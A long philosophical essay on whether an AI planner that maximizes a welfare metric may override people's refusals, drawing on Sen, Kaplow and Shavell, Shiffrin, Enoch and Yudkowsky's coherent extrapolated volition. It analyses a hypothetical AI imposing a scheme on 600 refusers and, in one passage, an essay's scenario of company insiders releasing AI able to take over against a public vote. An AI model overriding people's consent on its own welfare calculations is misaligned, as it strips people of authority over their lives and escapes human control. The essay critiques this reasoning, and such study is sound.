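The experimenters all found that people would give up control for a price. Someone who judges by welfare alone can take this as support, because it suggests that enough of some other good can make up for losing control. If being overruled by the AI planner took away 16.7% of each refuser's original life satisfaction of 6.0, each would lose 1 point, which was too little to stop the scheme. Life satisfaction is not money, so the calculation is only an illustration.

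The experiments were, however, designed to find finite prices. A Zurich principal had no way to rule out delegating altogether, because the highest minimum effort she could require was 100, and the agent was free to choose 100. Principals set the minimum that high in 1.9% of cases, and some of them might have asked for more. The decisions also all involved modest sums, and a person who would accept payment to let a stranger pick a lottery for them might refuse any amount to let a stranger pick their friends.

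Being willing to pay a lot to make a decision does not give someone the right to make it either. Parents might pay a great deal to choose whom their adult children marry. The Zurich principals were paying partly for a decision that set someone else's earnings. Likewise, the 27.1% who would pay to avoid choosing a lottery do not lose their claim to choose it for that reason.

People care about choice even when it is someone else's. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries, as spectators, to compare sets of options for other people, and an overwhelming majority gave freedom some value in itself. This is evidence that a metric should include freedom, and including it would narrow the measurement gap.

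These experiments do not close the permission gap, because participants gave up control on terms they had accepted. In Zurich, the agent took over only if he met the principal's minimum. Her premium measures what it would take for her to agree, but it does not establish what anyone may do without her agreement. Similarly, a homeowner who would sell for $300,000 has not sold her house if a stranger moves in and leaves her the money.

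## Can a better measure of welfare close the gap?

If people will give up money to make a decision themselves, a metric that ignores control leaves out something they value. A designer can repair the metric by adding a term for autonomy. In the simplest version, the AI planner deducts a fixed number of points for every refusal it overrides. It would still impose its scheme on all 1,000 people if the deduction were 1 point, but not if it were 3. That calculation assumes the planner must either impose the scheme on everyone or drop it, but it could also enrol only the 400 people who said yes.

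Suppose each person would gain or lose the same amount whether the scheme covered 400 people or 1,000. The 400 volunteers would then gain between 540 and 640 points in total, depending on how many of the 50 people who lose from the scheme are among them.

| Deduction per overridden refusal | Net points with everyone enrolled | Net points with volunteers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 540 to 640 |
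| 1 | 900 | 540 to 640 |
| 2 | 300 | 540 to 640 |
| 3 | −300 | 540 to 640 |

A planner that deducts 1 point for each person it overrides imposes the scheme on everyone, while one that deducts 2 points exempts the refusers. The decision changes once the deduction exceeds the average refuser's expected gain, which is between 1.43 and 1.6 points. In the all-or-nothing calculation, it did not change until 2.5 points, because the volunteers' gains offset part of the deductions for overriding the refusers. With a deduction of 2 points, the all-or-nothing planner would have imposed the scheme even though it calculated that the average refuser would end up worse off.

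The example doesn't show whether the right deduction is 1 point or 2. The experiments on control found large differences between people, so a careful planner would estimate the deduction separately for each person. Even with perfect estimates, the planner would still override some people, though only those whose gain exceeded what they lost by being overruled.

A designer might instead include in the metric how much of their own life each person directs. Suppose the scheme lowers everyone's self-direction from 8 to 4 on a 0–10 scale and raises average life satisfaction by 1.5 points. With weights of 20% on self-direction and 80% on life satisfaction, the average score rises by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 4), and the planner enrols all 1,000 people. With equal weights, it falls by 1.25 points, and the planner withholds the scheme even from the 400 who want it. No weight reliably picks out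 those 400, because the score measures how much control people have, not whether they agreed to give it up.

Laukkonen and colleagues propose letting users and communities decide what the system pursues. This would take the choice of weights away from the designer, but only by asking people for permission.

### What averages and totals hide

If everyone in the example started at 6.0, the planner could also have reached an average of 7.5 by raising 750 people to 9 and lowering 250 to 3. The average also doesn't show who objected. The 50 losers might all have volunteered, or they might all have been among the 600 who refused. The second case seems worse.

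Giving extra weight to the worst off would at least count against the plan that lowers 250 people to 3. Such a metric is still welfarist, meaning that it ranks situations only by how well off each person is. Utilitarianism, the best-known welfarist view, adds up everyone's welfare.

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, reports an example that the economist Amartya Sen used against welfarism in general. A government can make a poor person better off either by giving them some of a rich person's wealth or by letting them torture the rich person, which they enjoy. Sen stipulates that each person's welfare is the same under both policies. A welfarist must therefore rank the policies equally, however much weight the metric gives to the worst off.

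Bernard Williams raised a similar case against utilitarianism. In it, a large majority is so prejudiced against a small minority that its members are uncomfortable just knowing the minority is there. Adding up everyone's feelings might favour removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that such cases are fantasies, since no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh what the Jews suffered. Chang answers that the desires needn't be intense if enough people share them. If each member of the majority gains 0.01 points and each person expelled loses 5, expulsion raises the total once the majority is more than 500 times as large as the minority.

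Hare also argued that people's ordinary moral principles are meant for ordinary situations, so conflicting with them in cases nobody will ever meet doesn't count against a theory. This is a reasonable defence against many thought experiments, but it is weaker when applied to AI, which could make some of the strange cases real.

### Replacing people with happier beings

A planner that maximises average welfare can raise the average by getting rid of people who are below it. If everyone began at 6.0, the 50 losers are now at 5.6 and the other 950 people are at 7.6. Removing the 50 would raise the average from 7.5 to 7.6.

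Maximising total welfare avoids this problem, because everyone whose life is worth living adds to the total, but it creates another. In 1974 Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Parfit replied that nobody can really imagine a being millions of times better off than a happy person. His reply has less force against a large number of beings who are each only somewhat happier than people.

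Suppose the resources that support the 1,000 people could instead run 10,000 digital minds, each with a welfare of 9. Replacing the people would raise the total from 7,500 points to 90,000. If all 1,000 objected, the planner would have to deduct more than 82.5 points per refusal for replacement to lower the total, even though the welfare scale stops at 10.

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues that this kind of reasoning already endangers humanity. According to the essay, a large fraction of people in AI development hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, which would support giving AI systems the resources people live on if those systems turn out to be sentient and can produce more pleasure per watt than humans. In one of the essay's hypothetical scenarios, the public votes to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians inside a company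 might think the vote too harmful to the AIs' future welfare, and release systems able to take over.

The essay's evidence that utilitarians are influential is uneven. Much of it consists of ties between senior staff, especially at Anthropic, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Such ties show that people know the ideas, but not that they accept the extreme conclusions. The essay also cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they think humanity's AI successors would be morally better. That is alarming if true, but it is one person's estimate. The essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

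Utilitarians can reply that, in practice, leaving humans a small share of resources would barely reduce total welfare. In a paper that the essay criticises, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. If welfare is roughly proportional to resources, the human share lowers the total by no more than about 0.01%. Even slight doubt about utilitarianism, or about whether machines feel anything, could justify accepting so small a loss. Utilitarians can add that overturning a democratic vote would cause conflict and distrust, which also reduce welfare.

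AI Frontiers responds that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee such a compromise, so utilitarians may have to choose between protecting humanity and keeping open the chance of an enormous total of welfare. How serious this problem is depends on how often the two goals conflict. But the compromise justifies humanity's share only by how little it reduces the total. If keeping that share reduced the total by a lot, people's unwillingness to give it up would count only as much as the unhappiness of losing it.

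The essay's own alternative, Eigenism, weights each person's welfare by how closely connected they are to whoever is judging. This would make it much harder to justify replacing people with strangers, digital or otherwise. But a planner could still override people it was closely connected to, as loving parents sometimes overrule their children.

### Sen's liberal paradox

A designer might try to write people's rights into the ranking, so that an outcome scores higher whenever it respects what someone chose within their own life. Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even very modest rights of this kind can conflict with the weak Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is the better outcome. In his example of such a right, if you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would rather see them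 white. The conflict can arise when just two people each have the final say over one personal matter.

His example has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the Lewd enjoy it. The Lewd would like to read it, but would be even more pleased to see the Prude made to suffer through it. So the Prude's order of preference is nobody, Prude, Lewd, and the Lewd's is Prude, Lewd, nobody. The conflict takes three steps to derive:

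1. "The Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what the Lewd reads. That is the Lewd's own business, and he prefers to read it. So "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
2. "Nobody reads it" and "the Prude reads it" differ only in what the Prude reads. He prefers not to. So "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
3. Both of them would rather the Prude read it than the Lewd. By the Pareto principle, "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

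The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it. A metric cannot reproduce this pattern because it gives each outcome a number. If the first number is higher than the second, and the second is higher than the third, the third cannot be higher than the first. Even a planner who measured perfectly what the two men wanted could not score the outcomes in a way that respected both their rights and their shared preference.

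Nozick's solution was to take rights out of the ranking. People first exercise their rights, which settles some features of the world, and society then ranks the remaining options. The Prude declines to read the book, which eliminates "Prude", and the Lewd decides to read it, which eliminates "nobody". This leaves society with only "Lewd" and nothing to rank.

On this approach, the AI planner would treat the 600 refusals as limits on what it may consider, however high the excluded options score. It could still use a metric within those limits. In *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, Baujard (2022) separates welfarism as an ethical view from the welfare measures that economists use in practice, and someone can use the measures without holding the view. Nozick's solution can leave society with an outcome that everyone likes less than another. Here the Lewd reads the book, although both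 men would have preferred the Prude to read it.

Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people should be able to trade their rights. The Prude could agree to read the book if the Lewd agreed not to, and both would get what they want. Forbidding this contract in the name of liberty would be odd, and Chang argues that the freedom to waive a right is itself a liberal principle.

Sen objected that Gibbard's approach always sacrifices a person's preference about what he reads himself to his meddlesome preference about what somebody else reads. He also argued that the contract would be hard to enforce, since the Lewd could not easily check that the Prude had really read the book, and that either man might refuse to trade because he believes people should choose their own books. Sen concluded that society should sometimes reject what everyone prefers if those preferences are illiberal.

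Chang replies that the enforcement problem concerns whether society can achieve the trade, not whether the trade would be good. Chang is right about the ranking, but how society achieves the trade matters a great deal for consent. A planner who predicted that both men would sign might hand the book to the Prude without asking. The result would be the same as under Gibbard's contract, but neither man would have waived a right.

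### The Kaplow-Shavell theorem

Sen's result left open whether some other way of scoring rights or fairness could avoid the conflict. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001) proved that, under one further condition, none can. Any measure that gives weight to something besides individuals' welfare must sometimes rank one situation above another in which everyone is better off.

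The condition is continuity, which requires that a tiny change in some good that everybody wants produces only a tiny change in the overall score. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a measure, *W*, gives some weight to something other than welfare. Then there must be two possible situations, A and B, in which every person is exactly as well off, but *W* scores A higher. If no such pair existed, knowing everyone's welfare would always be enough to work out the score.
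2. Change B by giving each person a little more of the good. Call the result B+. Everyone is better off in B+ than in B, and therefore better off than in A.
3. By continuity, if the extra amount is small enough, the score of B+ is only slightly higher than the score of B. It is therefore still below the score of A.
4. So *W* ranks A above B+, although every single person is better off in B+.

We can construct such a case for the planner. In situation A, 1,000 people have chosen their own homes, and each has a welfare of 7.0. In situation B, the planner has assigned the homes despite 600 refusals, and each person's welfare is also 7.0 after subtracting any resentment and any lost satisfaction from choosing. If the planner deducts another point per refusal, A scores 7,000 and B scores 6,400. Raising everyone's welfare in B to 7.5 increases B's score to 6,900. The planner still prefers A, even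 though all 1,000 people are worse off there than in B.

The theorem applies when the deduction represents missing permission, over and above anything the person lost. A designer who tries to close the permission gap with a continuous score therefore has to accept that it will sometimes give a higher score to an option that makes everybody worse off. There is no such conflict if the deduction corrects for a loss of welfare that the original score missed, because this repairs the measurement gap and the metric is still welfarist.

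Kaplow and Shavell think this is a good reason to give such considerations no independent weight. In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000), they add an argument that does not need continuity. It concerns cases where everyone is in the same position, such as drivers who are all equally likely to cause an accident or be hurt in one. If a principle of fairness leads society to pick a rule with lower overall welfare, every driver must lose by the same amount. Kaplow and Shavell find it hard to see whom the principle would protect.

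This is a problem for a defender of consent, but it doesn't justify the planner's original scheme. Fifty people lost out under that scheme, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply to it. The proof also doesn't show that a measure with a term for consent will go wrong often or by much.

When everyone really would be better off, the planner could often just ask for their consent. Kaplow and Shavell assume that people fully understand how each situation affects them, and people who understood that they would all gain would often agree. The hard cases arise when nobody can ask in time, or when people like the result but object to somebody else imposing it. In these cases, a defender of consent has to say that permission can matter more than a benefit to everyone concerned. Kaplow and Shavell are right that this claim needs an argument, but the theorem cannot rule out a good one.

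### Can fairness give way to unanimity?

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) commented on the theorem and, according to Kaplow and Shavell's 2004 reply, accepted that it was valid for a single society with a given set of preferences. But social choice theorists usually use "welfarism" in a stronger sense, which also requires a method to rank patterns of welfare the same way in every possible society, whatever people there prefer. Extending the theorem to this stronger sense requires further assumptions.

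Kaplow and Shavell agreed but said the point did not matter for their purpose, because familiar principles of fairness already give weight to more than welfare within one society. A principle of consent does too, since anyone who thinks it matters whether the planner asked will rank two equally happy versions of the same town differently if the planner asked in only one of them. The comment narrows what the theorem proves about welfarism, but it does not much help someone who wants to score consent.

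Chang's earlier proposal, in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), offers more. Fairness decides whenever people's preferences conflict, but if everyone prefers some other option to the fairest one, we choose that option instead. Chang describes this as treating fairness as a right that people can waive. Such a ranking uses information besides welfare and never leaves everyone worse off than they could have been.

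It avoids the theorem by giving up continuity. Kaplow and Shavell object that a benefit of a billionth of a cent each could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replies that this could happen only if everyone, including those treated unfairly, preferred to take the benefit. If the fairest option is to leave the 600 refusers alone, the planner could impose its scheme when all 1,000 people prefer it but not when only 999 do. This jump is strange in a method of scoring outcomes but much less strange in a rule about permission, since a contract signed by 999 people does not bind someone who didn't sign it.

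Chang's ranking also breaks a condition called independence, which requires that the comparison between two options not depend on whether a third is available. In Sen's example, the Prude will agree to read the book only if the Lewd would otherwise read it. "Nobody" ranks above "Prude" if the Lewd cannot read the book, perhaps because he does not know the language, and below it if he can. Kaplow and Shavell call such reversals absurd, but people often waive a right because of what will happen if they don't.

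So a ranking can respect something close to consent without making everyone worse off. But it depends on a preference that everyone shares, and people can want an outcome without having permitted anyone to bring it about. Chang's planner would treat 1,000 matching preferences as 1,000 waivers. Anyone who thinks the planner must actually ask for permission needs a rule about how the planner acts, as Nozick proposed, as well as a ranking of results.

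### Winners who could compensate losers

Policy makers seldom find a change that harms nobody, so they often use a weaker test. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they ever pay. Economists call such a change a potential Pareto improvement, and much cost-benefit analysis relies on this test.

The planner's scheme passes the test easily, because the 50 losers lost 20 points in total and the 950 winners gained 1,520. If welfare could be transferred like money, each winner could give up about 0.02 points and nobody would be worse off. But unless the winners compensate the losers, those 50 people are still worse off. The test shows that a better arrangement was possible, but that is a poor reason for leaving them without it.

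If the winners do compensate the losers, the scheme becomes an actual Pareto improvement, at least according to the metric. But only the losers receive anything, and most of the people who refused were not among them, so compensation for lost welfare does not address their objection.

It is also unclear how anyone would know that the payment was enough. The economics blog interfluidity points out that nobody can establish this scientifically without unanimous agreement, because people have idiosyncratic attachments. Someone's assigned flat may be better by every measure the planner has, but it isn't the one where their children grew up. The obvious way to find out is to ask people what they would accept, but the same post notes that they can hold out for more than they lost. One of the 50 might demand 100 points for a loss of 0.4 because the scheme cannot proceed without them. A refusal is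 therefore useful evidence that someone would lose from a change, but a poor measure of how much they would lose.

### If every refusal counts as a loss

A designer could avoid all these conflicts by treating refusal as proof of harm. Whenever someone refused, the planner would record a loss large enough to cancel any benefit from overriding them. It would then never override anybody, and its metric would appear to measure only welfare.

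We could then no longer use the metric to explain why refusals matter. We would say the planner should leave the 600 alone because overriding them would make them worse off, but we would know that only because they had refused. The metric would also record the same loss for someone who turned down a flat because they misread the address as for someone who could not bear to leave their friends.

Chang's answer to one of Sen's objections has a version of this problem. If the Lewd declines to trade because he believes people should choose their own books, Chang infers that, all things considered, he does not prefer the outcome of the trade. The Pareto principle then no longer favours the trade, and the conflict disappears, but only because the refusal now counts as a preference. The conflict returns if welfare means happiness, because both men might be happier after the trade and still refuse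 it on principle.

A more informative metric would measure the harm of being overruled separately, for example through distress, damaged trust or later regret. Planners could then use it to explain why overriding people usually makes their lives worse, and they might find that they should do it far less often than they are tempted to. But some people who refused and were overruled would have lost nothing, and the metric would give planners no reason to have respected their refusal.

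## If people end up better off, why does it matter that they did not agree?

No matter how well a planner measures welfare, it will find some people it could overrule without making their lives worse. To argue that it should leave them alone, we need a reason that does not depend on how they would fare. In 1999 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin addressed this problem with a case about gold falling from the sky.

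In an example of Shiffrin's, a rich man called Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island. He cannot visit or contact them, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each, trying not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. If it had missed him, it would have landed at somebody else's feet, so he could not have had the gold without the injury. Unlucky agrees that he is better off overall, but he isn't sure he would have accepted the risk if Wealthy had asked. Shiffrin thinks Wealthy still owes him compensation for the broken arm.

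Suppose a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while dragging her out of the water. Few people would think the rescuer owed her anything. Yet both Wealthy and the rescuer injured a stranger who had not agreed to it, and both left the stranger better off.

### Preventing harm and giving benefits

Shiffrin explains the difference by the purpose of each injury. The rescuer caused a lesser harm to prevent a greater one, while Wealthy caused a harm to give a pure benefit, meaning a benefit other than the prevention or removal of a harm. She holds that people may generally do what the rescuer did without consent, but may not do what Wealthy did.

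The answer depends on what harm is. A common view puts harm and benefit on one scale, so that an event harms people if it moves them down and benefits them if it moves them up. On that view, Wealthy and the rescuer both moved a stranger up. Shiffrin instead takes harms to be particular conditions, such as pain, disability and death, that put people's circumstances in conflict with their will. A rescuer can assume that almost anyone would want to avoid these conditions, but people differ much more in how badly they want great wealth and what they would go through to get it.

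MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, lecture notes on the 1999 paper, objects that Wealthy might have killed somebody. Dropping heavy objects near people is reckless even if they all miss, and this could be why his behaviour seems wrong. If Wealthy knew that a cube could never do worse than break an arm, many people would still expect him to pay for Unlucky's treatment, but fewer would say that he should not have dropped the gold. This version of the case supports a duty to compensate better than it supports a ban.

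Another option is to keep the single scale but count losses more heavily than gains. Suppose the broken arm is a loss of 10 points and the gold a gain of 50. If losses count double, Wealthy's act still produces a net gain of 30 points. This approach would explain why people are cautious about harming others to benefit them, but a large enough gift would always justify the harm. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, describes a similar, weaker version of her own view. The benefit might have to be larger than the harm that a rescuer would have to prevent, or the benefactor might need a good motive and have to accept liability for the damage.

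Perhaps the two cases differ because the drowning woman would surely have agreed and Unlucky might not have. Shiffrin answers that they would still differ even if both were equally likely to agree, but that is doubtful. If we knew that Unlucky would gladly accept a broken arm for $5 million, Wealthy's act would look much more like the rescuer's.

Shiffrin's main subject in 1999 was having children. Creating a child does not rescue the child from anything, but every life includes pain and ends in death, and no child agrees to this. Shiffrin accepts that all parents therefore impose serious burdens without consent, and thinks this helps explain why they owe their children support. MIT OpenCourseWare replies that someone could be more certain that ordinary parents owe no damages than that her premises are true. The reply is fair. However, parents take on years of demanding responsibility for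 a life they started, which is roughly what the weaker version of her view would require.

The AI planner's 1,000 people did not need rescuing. They rated their lives at 6.0 on average, and the scheme seems to have given most of them pure benefit, so Shiffrin's argument counts against it wherever it did harm. It harmed the 50 people who lost. It probably also harmed many refusers who gained, at least for a while, because moving a woman out of a home she wants to keep puts her circumstances at odds with her will. But if she accepts the move and settles in within a week, little harm remains, and an objection on her behalf has to rest on something else.

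### Hume's house

In the eighteenth century, a contractor repaired the philosopher David Hume's house without his consent and billed him for the work. Hume argued in court that if he had to pay, tradesmen could go around Edinburgh making whatever repairs they saw fit and billing the owners. Butt's *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* retells the story from the political philosopher Michael Sandel.

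The argument holds even if the contractor did excellent work. Every tradesman thinks his own repairs are necessary, so the rule Hume feared would let tradesmen spend other people's money on their own judgement. If the repairs were free, Hume could no longer complain that he had wanted the money for something else, but he could still object that the workmen were on his roof without his permission.

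Butt thinks an unrequested benefit can sometimes create a duty. In one of his examples, a woman leaves a topiarist £1,000 and a note asking for her hedge to be cut into the shape of a peacock. An enemy of hers swaps the note, and the topiarist cuts her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour had written to order the same work at the same price but forgot to post the letter. When Butt asks audiences whether the neighbour should give the woman his £1,000, they divide sharply.

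Even if he should, he would owe the money to someone who lost it through another person's wrongdoing. The enemy who arranged the benefit could not charge him for it. Similarly, the planner's operators could not tell the 600 that they owed them something for their higher scores.

### Who knows best and who decides

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a competent adult's own good is never a sufficient reason to force them to do something. But he allowed a passer-by to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), Enoch uses a version of this case in which the two people share no language and would have to wait for an interpreter.

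Mill had two main reasons for leaving people alone. People usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone who might interfere. They also develop judgement and character by making choices, so a life that someone else has arranged lacks something even if the arrangements are good.

If the planner can forecast a woman's satisfaction better than she can, Mill's point about choosing is still a reason to let her decide, but his point about knowledge is not. Enoch similarly holds that an autonomous life is better, other things being equal, because it is autonomous. But Mill was a utilitarian, and Enoch's claim is also about how well lives go, so a planner could include autonomy in its metric and still overrule people.

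In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg argued that competent adults are entitled to decide what happens to them, even when they decide badly. He therefore accepted soft paternalism but rejected hard paternalism. A soft paternalist stops a man about to cross a dangerous bridge only long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, and lets him cross if he knows and still wants to, while a hard paternalist would stop him anyway.

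Feinberg's approach would allow the planner to check that the 600 had understood the offer, but would then require it to accept a refusal. Feinberg sensibly set a higher standard of voluntariness for choices that are riskier or harder to reverse. But an official who can keep raising that standard will find almost no refusal voluntary enough to respect, and soft paternalism will then permit nearly everything that hard paternalism does.

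Rights-based philosophers treat consent as a way for people to use their authority over their own lives. On this view, the 600 refusals matter even without evidence that the scheme would hurt anyone. Kaplow and Shavell asked whom a principle protects if following it leaves everyone worse off. A defender of rights can answer that it protects people's authority to decide for themselves, but has to accept that some people will use that authority to choose worse lives.

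Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they value consent for what it does. Asking people reveals what they want, and a rule against overriding their refusals protects them from planners who overrate their own forecasts. The rule becomes less useful as forecasts improve. Suppose overriding a refusal raises a person's satisfaction by 1.6 points when the planner is right and lowers it by 6 when the planner is wrong. The rule helps on average if the planner is wrong more than about one time in five. If the planner is wrong only one time in a hundred, the rule leaves people who refuse about 1.5 points less satisfied on average. A consequentialist who defends people's refusals today may therefore have to stop defending them as AI gets better at forecasting.

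### When a refusal may give way

Almost nobody thinks we always need people's permission to help them. Doctors treat unconscious patients in emergencies, parents make children go to school, and the passer-by grabs the man at the bridge.

In each of these cases, the helper cannot get a competent and informed answer from the person. The patient cannot speak, the child cannot yet judge the matter, and the man has not considered whether to cross a bridge that will collapse. The helper's authority is also temporary. The doctor has to ask for consent once the patient wakes up, parents lose their say as the child grows up, and the passer-by has to release the man after explaining about the bridge.

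Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, denies that ignorance or a false belief makes a decision any less autonomous. If that is right, the passer-by cannot say that the man's decision to cross was not really his own. But the passer-by doesn't need that claim, because the man wanted to reach the other side without falling into the river, and stopping him serves the aims he actually has.

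The operators of a very capable AI could try to extend these exceptions to everyone, and might compare adults to children because adults know so little next to the system. But doctors already know far more medicine than their patients, and we treat that as a reason for doctors to explain things, while the patient still decides. Parents decide for young children because the children cannot yet form and weigh plans of their own, which adults can still do when an AI is cleverer than they are.

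Very large gains raise a different problem, because the person may have given a competent, informed refusal that someone wants to override. Enoch describes a conscious patient who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion only because he is afraid of needles. Enoch suspects, but isn't sure, that doctors may be permitted to give it to him anyway. Anyone who treats refusal as absolute has to accept letting the man lose decades of good life to avoid a pinprick, which does seem perverse.

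But this case is persuasive partly for reasons other than the size of the gain. The transfusion prevents a death, which on Shiffrin's account is easier to justify than giving a pure benefit, and the patient may himself wish he were rid of the fear. Suppose instead that he is healthy and likes himself as he is, and the needle would raise his life satisfaction from 6 to 9. The gain is still very large, but holding him down now looks much worse. So if a large enough gain can justify overriding a competent refusal, it probably has to be far larger for improvements than for rescues, and the planner's 1.6 points would fall far short.

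### What someone would have agreed to

A planner without permission can still claim that people would have given it. The political philosopher John Rawls used this kind of argument for a whole society, deriving principles of justice from an imagined agreement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes as a social contract among representatives of all adult members of a society. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A player might have agreed to an extra rule if the others had suggested it before the game, but that alone does not entitle them to enforce it halfway through.

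Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person. He also makes a less obvious objection, that hypothetical consent is redundant. Suppose an unconscious woman needs a transfusion and would agree to it because she wants to live. Her wish to live already seems a good enough reason to treat her. The fact that she would have consented follows from that wish and adds no further reason.

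Enoch replies that the doctor does not need to know the patient's reason for agreeing. She might agree because she fears death, because she trusts doctors, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. Any of these reasons would be enough, because each would lead her to agree. Her hypothetical consent can therefore make the treatment permissible, even though she would always have some further reason for giving it.

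Enoch compares two more unconscious patients to show that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. Neither would have agreed to treatment. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith, in his example, forbids transfusions, and the other is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the anxious patient, and that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling. Her refusal would express a commitment she endorses and builds her life around, while the anxious patient may see his fear as an obstacle. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent matters when the imagined conditions bring out what a person most deeply cares about.

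People can want two things from autonomy. They can want a life that fits their deepest commitments, which Enoch calls non-alienation, and they can want the final say over certain matters, which he calls sovereignty. Enoch's daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. His deepest commitments do not involve salt, and he may well agree with her about the risk, but he is entitled to decide what goes on his dinner. If he has asked for the salt, it does not matter that he would have decided otherwise under other conditions. Such hypothetical consent can sometimes achieve non-alienation, but it can never satisfy a claim to sovereignty.

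Enoch thinks sovereignty matters most in sex, where hypothetical consent could never override a refusal, and greatly in politics. A dictatorship whose laws matched everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship. The same criticism applies to the planner even if the assigned homes and jobs suit what the 600 care about most, because where they live and whom they befriend are at least as much their own business as the salt.

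Someone could reply that sovereignty is valuable only because people who have the final say usually end up with lives that fit them. Enoch leaves open whether one of the two values depends on the other. If sovereignty does depend on non-alienation, a planner that reliably gave people lives that fit them would remove most of the reason to respect their decisions. The salt case suggests that it doesn't, since Enoch still has a complaint even though nothing important to him is at stake.

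### Extrapolating humanity's wishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied a form of hypothetical consent to all of humanity. Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was asking what goal programmers should give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, but in a sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Working out what someone would want can require much more than correcting one mistake. Yudkowsky measures the "distance" of a prediction by how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. At a short distance the person would readily agree, at a medium distance they would first need long education and argument,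 and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. The AI would model people's minds in enough detail to predict these wishes, and would act where they agreed. Where it could not predict them, it would leave the options open. It would consider how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. If the AI simply multiplied numbers by strength, the minority would have to care more than six times as much to win.

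Yudkowsky argues that people should not overrule someone who has heard their argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of meddling for others' "own good". But these are reasons to distrust human helpers, and he says that a superintelligence calls for different precautions. In his scheme, a person's present decision has some weight, but a prediction that the person would later be horrified by the result can outweigh it. This protection, like the one Mill's argument from knowledge provides, weakens as the forecaster improves.

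He also proposed that the AI should need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Later in the same document he made this optional, because he had come to worry that if every large change needed broad agreement, humanity might never replace the programmers' first design with a better one.

One reader, Christian Rovner, told Yudkowsky that he was uncomfortable with a system that could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarians are right about coercion, his design is wrong. He still declined to include a list of rights, saying that if he drew up ten he would get at least three wrong. He argued that a collective process could later choose to give everyone individual rights, while a system that started with individual control could never go back. As a safeguard, he suggested that a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome, with the power to switch the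 AI off. This could prevent a catastrophe, but one person would then hold a veto on behalf of billions of people.

The proposal is a better form of hypothetical consent than most. It relies on what people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be, which is close to Enoch's test of what a person endorses on reflection. If it worked, it might well produce a world that fits people's deepest commitments. But like the benevolent dictatorship, it would not give them the final say.

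Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what wiser versions of people would want, does not require hypothetical consent from each person. He expects the AI to find something acceptable across the range of wishes it predicts for humanity as a whole, and warns that this may not match any individual's best decision. He considers the possibility that the wiser versions of 80% of people would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, who would not have agreed even hypothetically. One person normally cannot consent on another's behalf, even when the person consenting is a wiser version of themselves.

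The best reply is that the AI would extrapolate people's views about consent too. If humanity would, on reflection, want nobody overruled without being asked, the AI would start asking. If humanity would rather not have its wishes extrapolated at all, the AI would replace itself or shut down. Few proposals can correct themselves in this way. Even so, the programmers would have switched it on before anybody agreed, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that handing the decision to humanity would itself be the programmers' decision.

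He might defend this as an emergency. He thought other AI projects were likely to kill everyone, and he guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" from the AI rather than have it decide their futures. He also expected that people's direct votes would take over once they were wise enough. This resembles a doctor treating an unconscious patient and asking for her consent when she wakes up, except that most people can already be asked. An emergency might justify stopping a disaster before anyone could hold a vote, but not everything else that the AI predicted people would want. The AI would also judge when people had become wise enough for their votes to count.

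Extrapolation could still be very useful to someone who intends to ask. An AI that knew where Fred's diamond was could tell him, and he would then choose box B himself. At a short distance, the AI can nearly always explain, so it doesn't need extrapolation as a substitute for consent. The claim that Fred has in some sense agreed is weakest at a long distance, where the AI cannot explain.

### Gratitude after the fact

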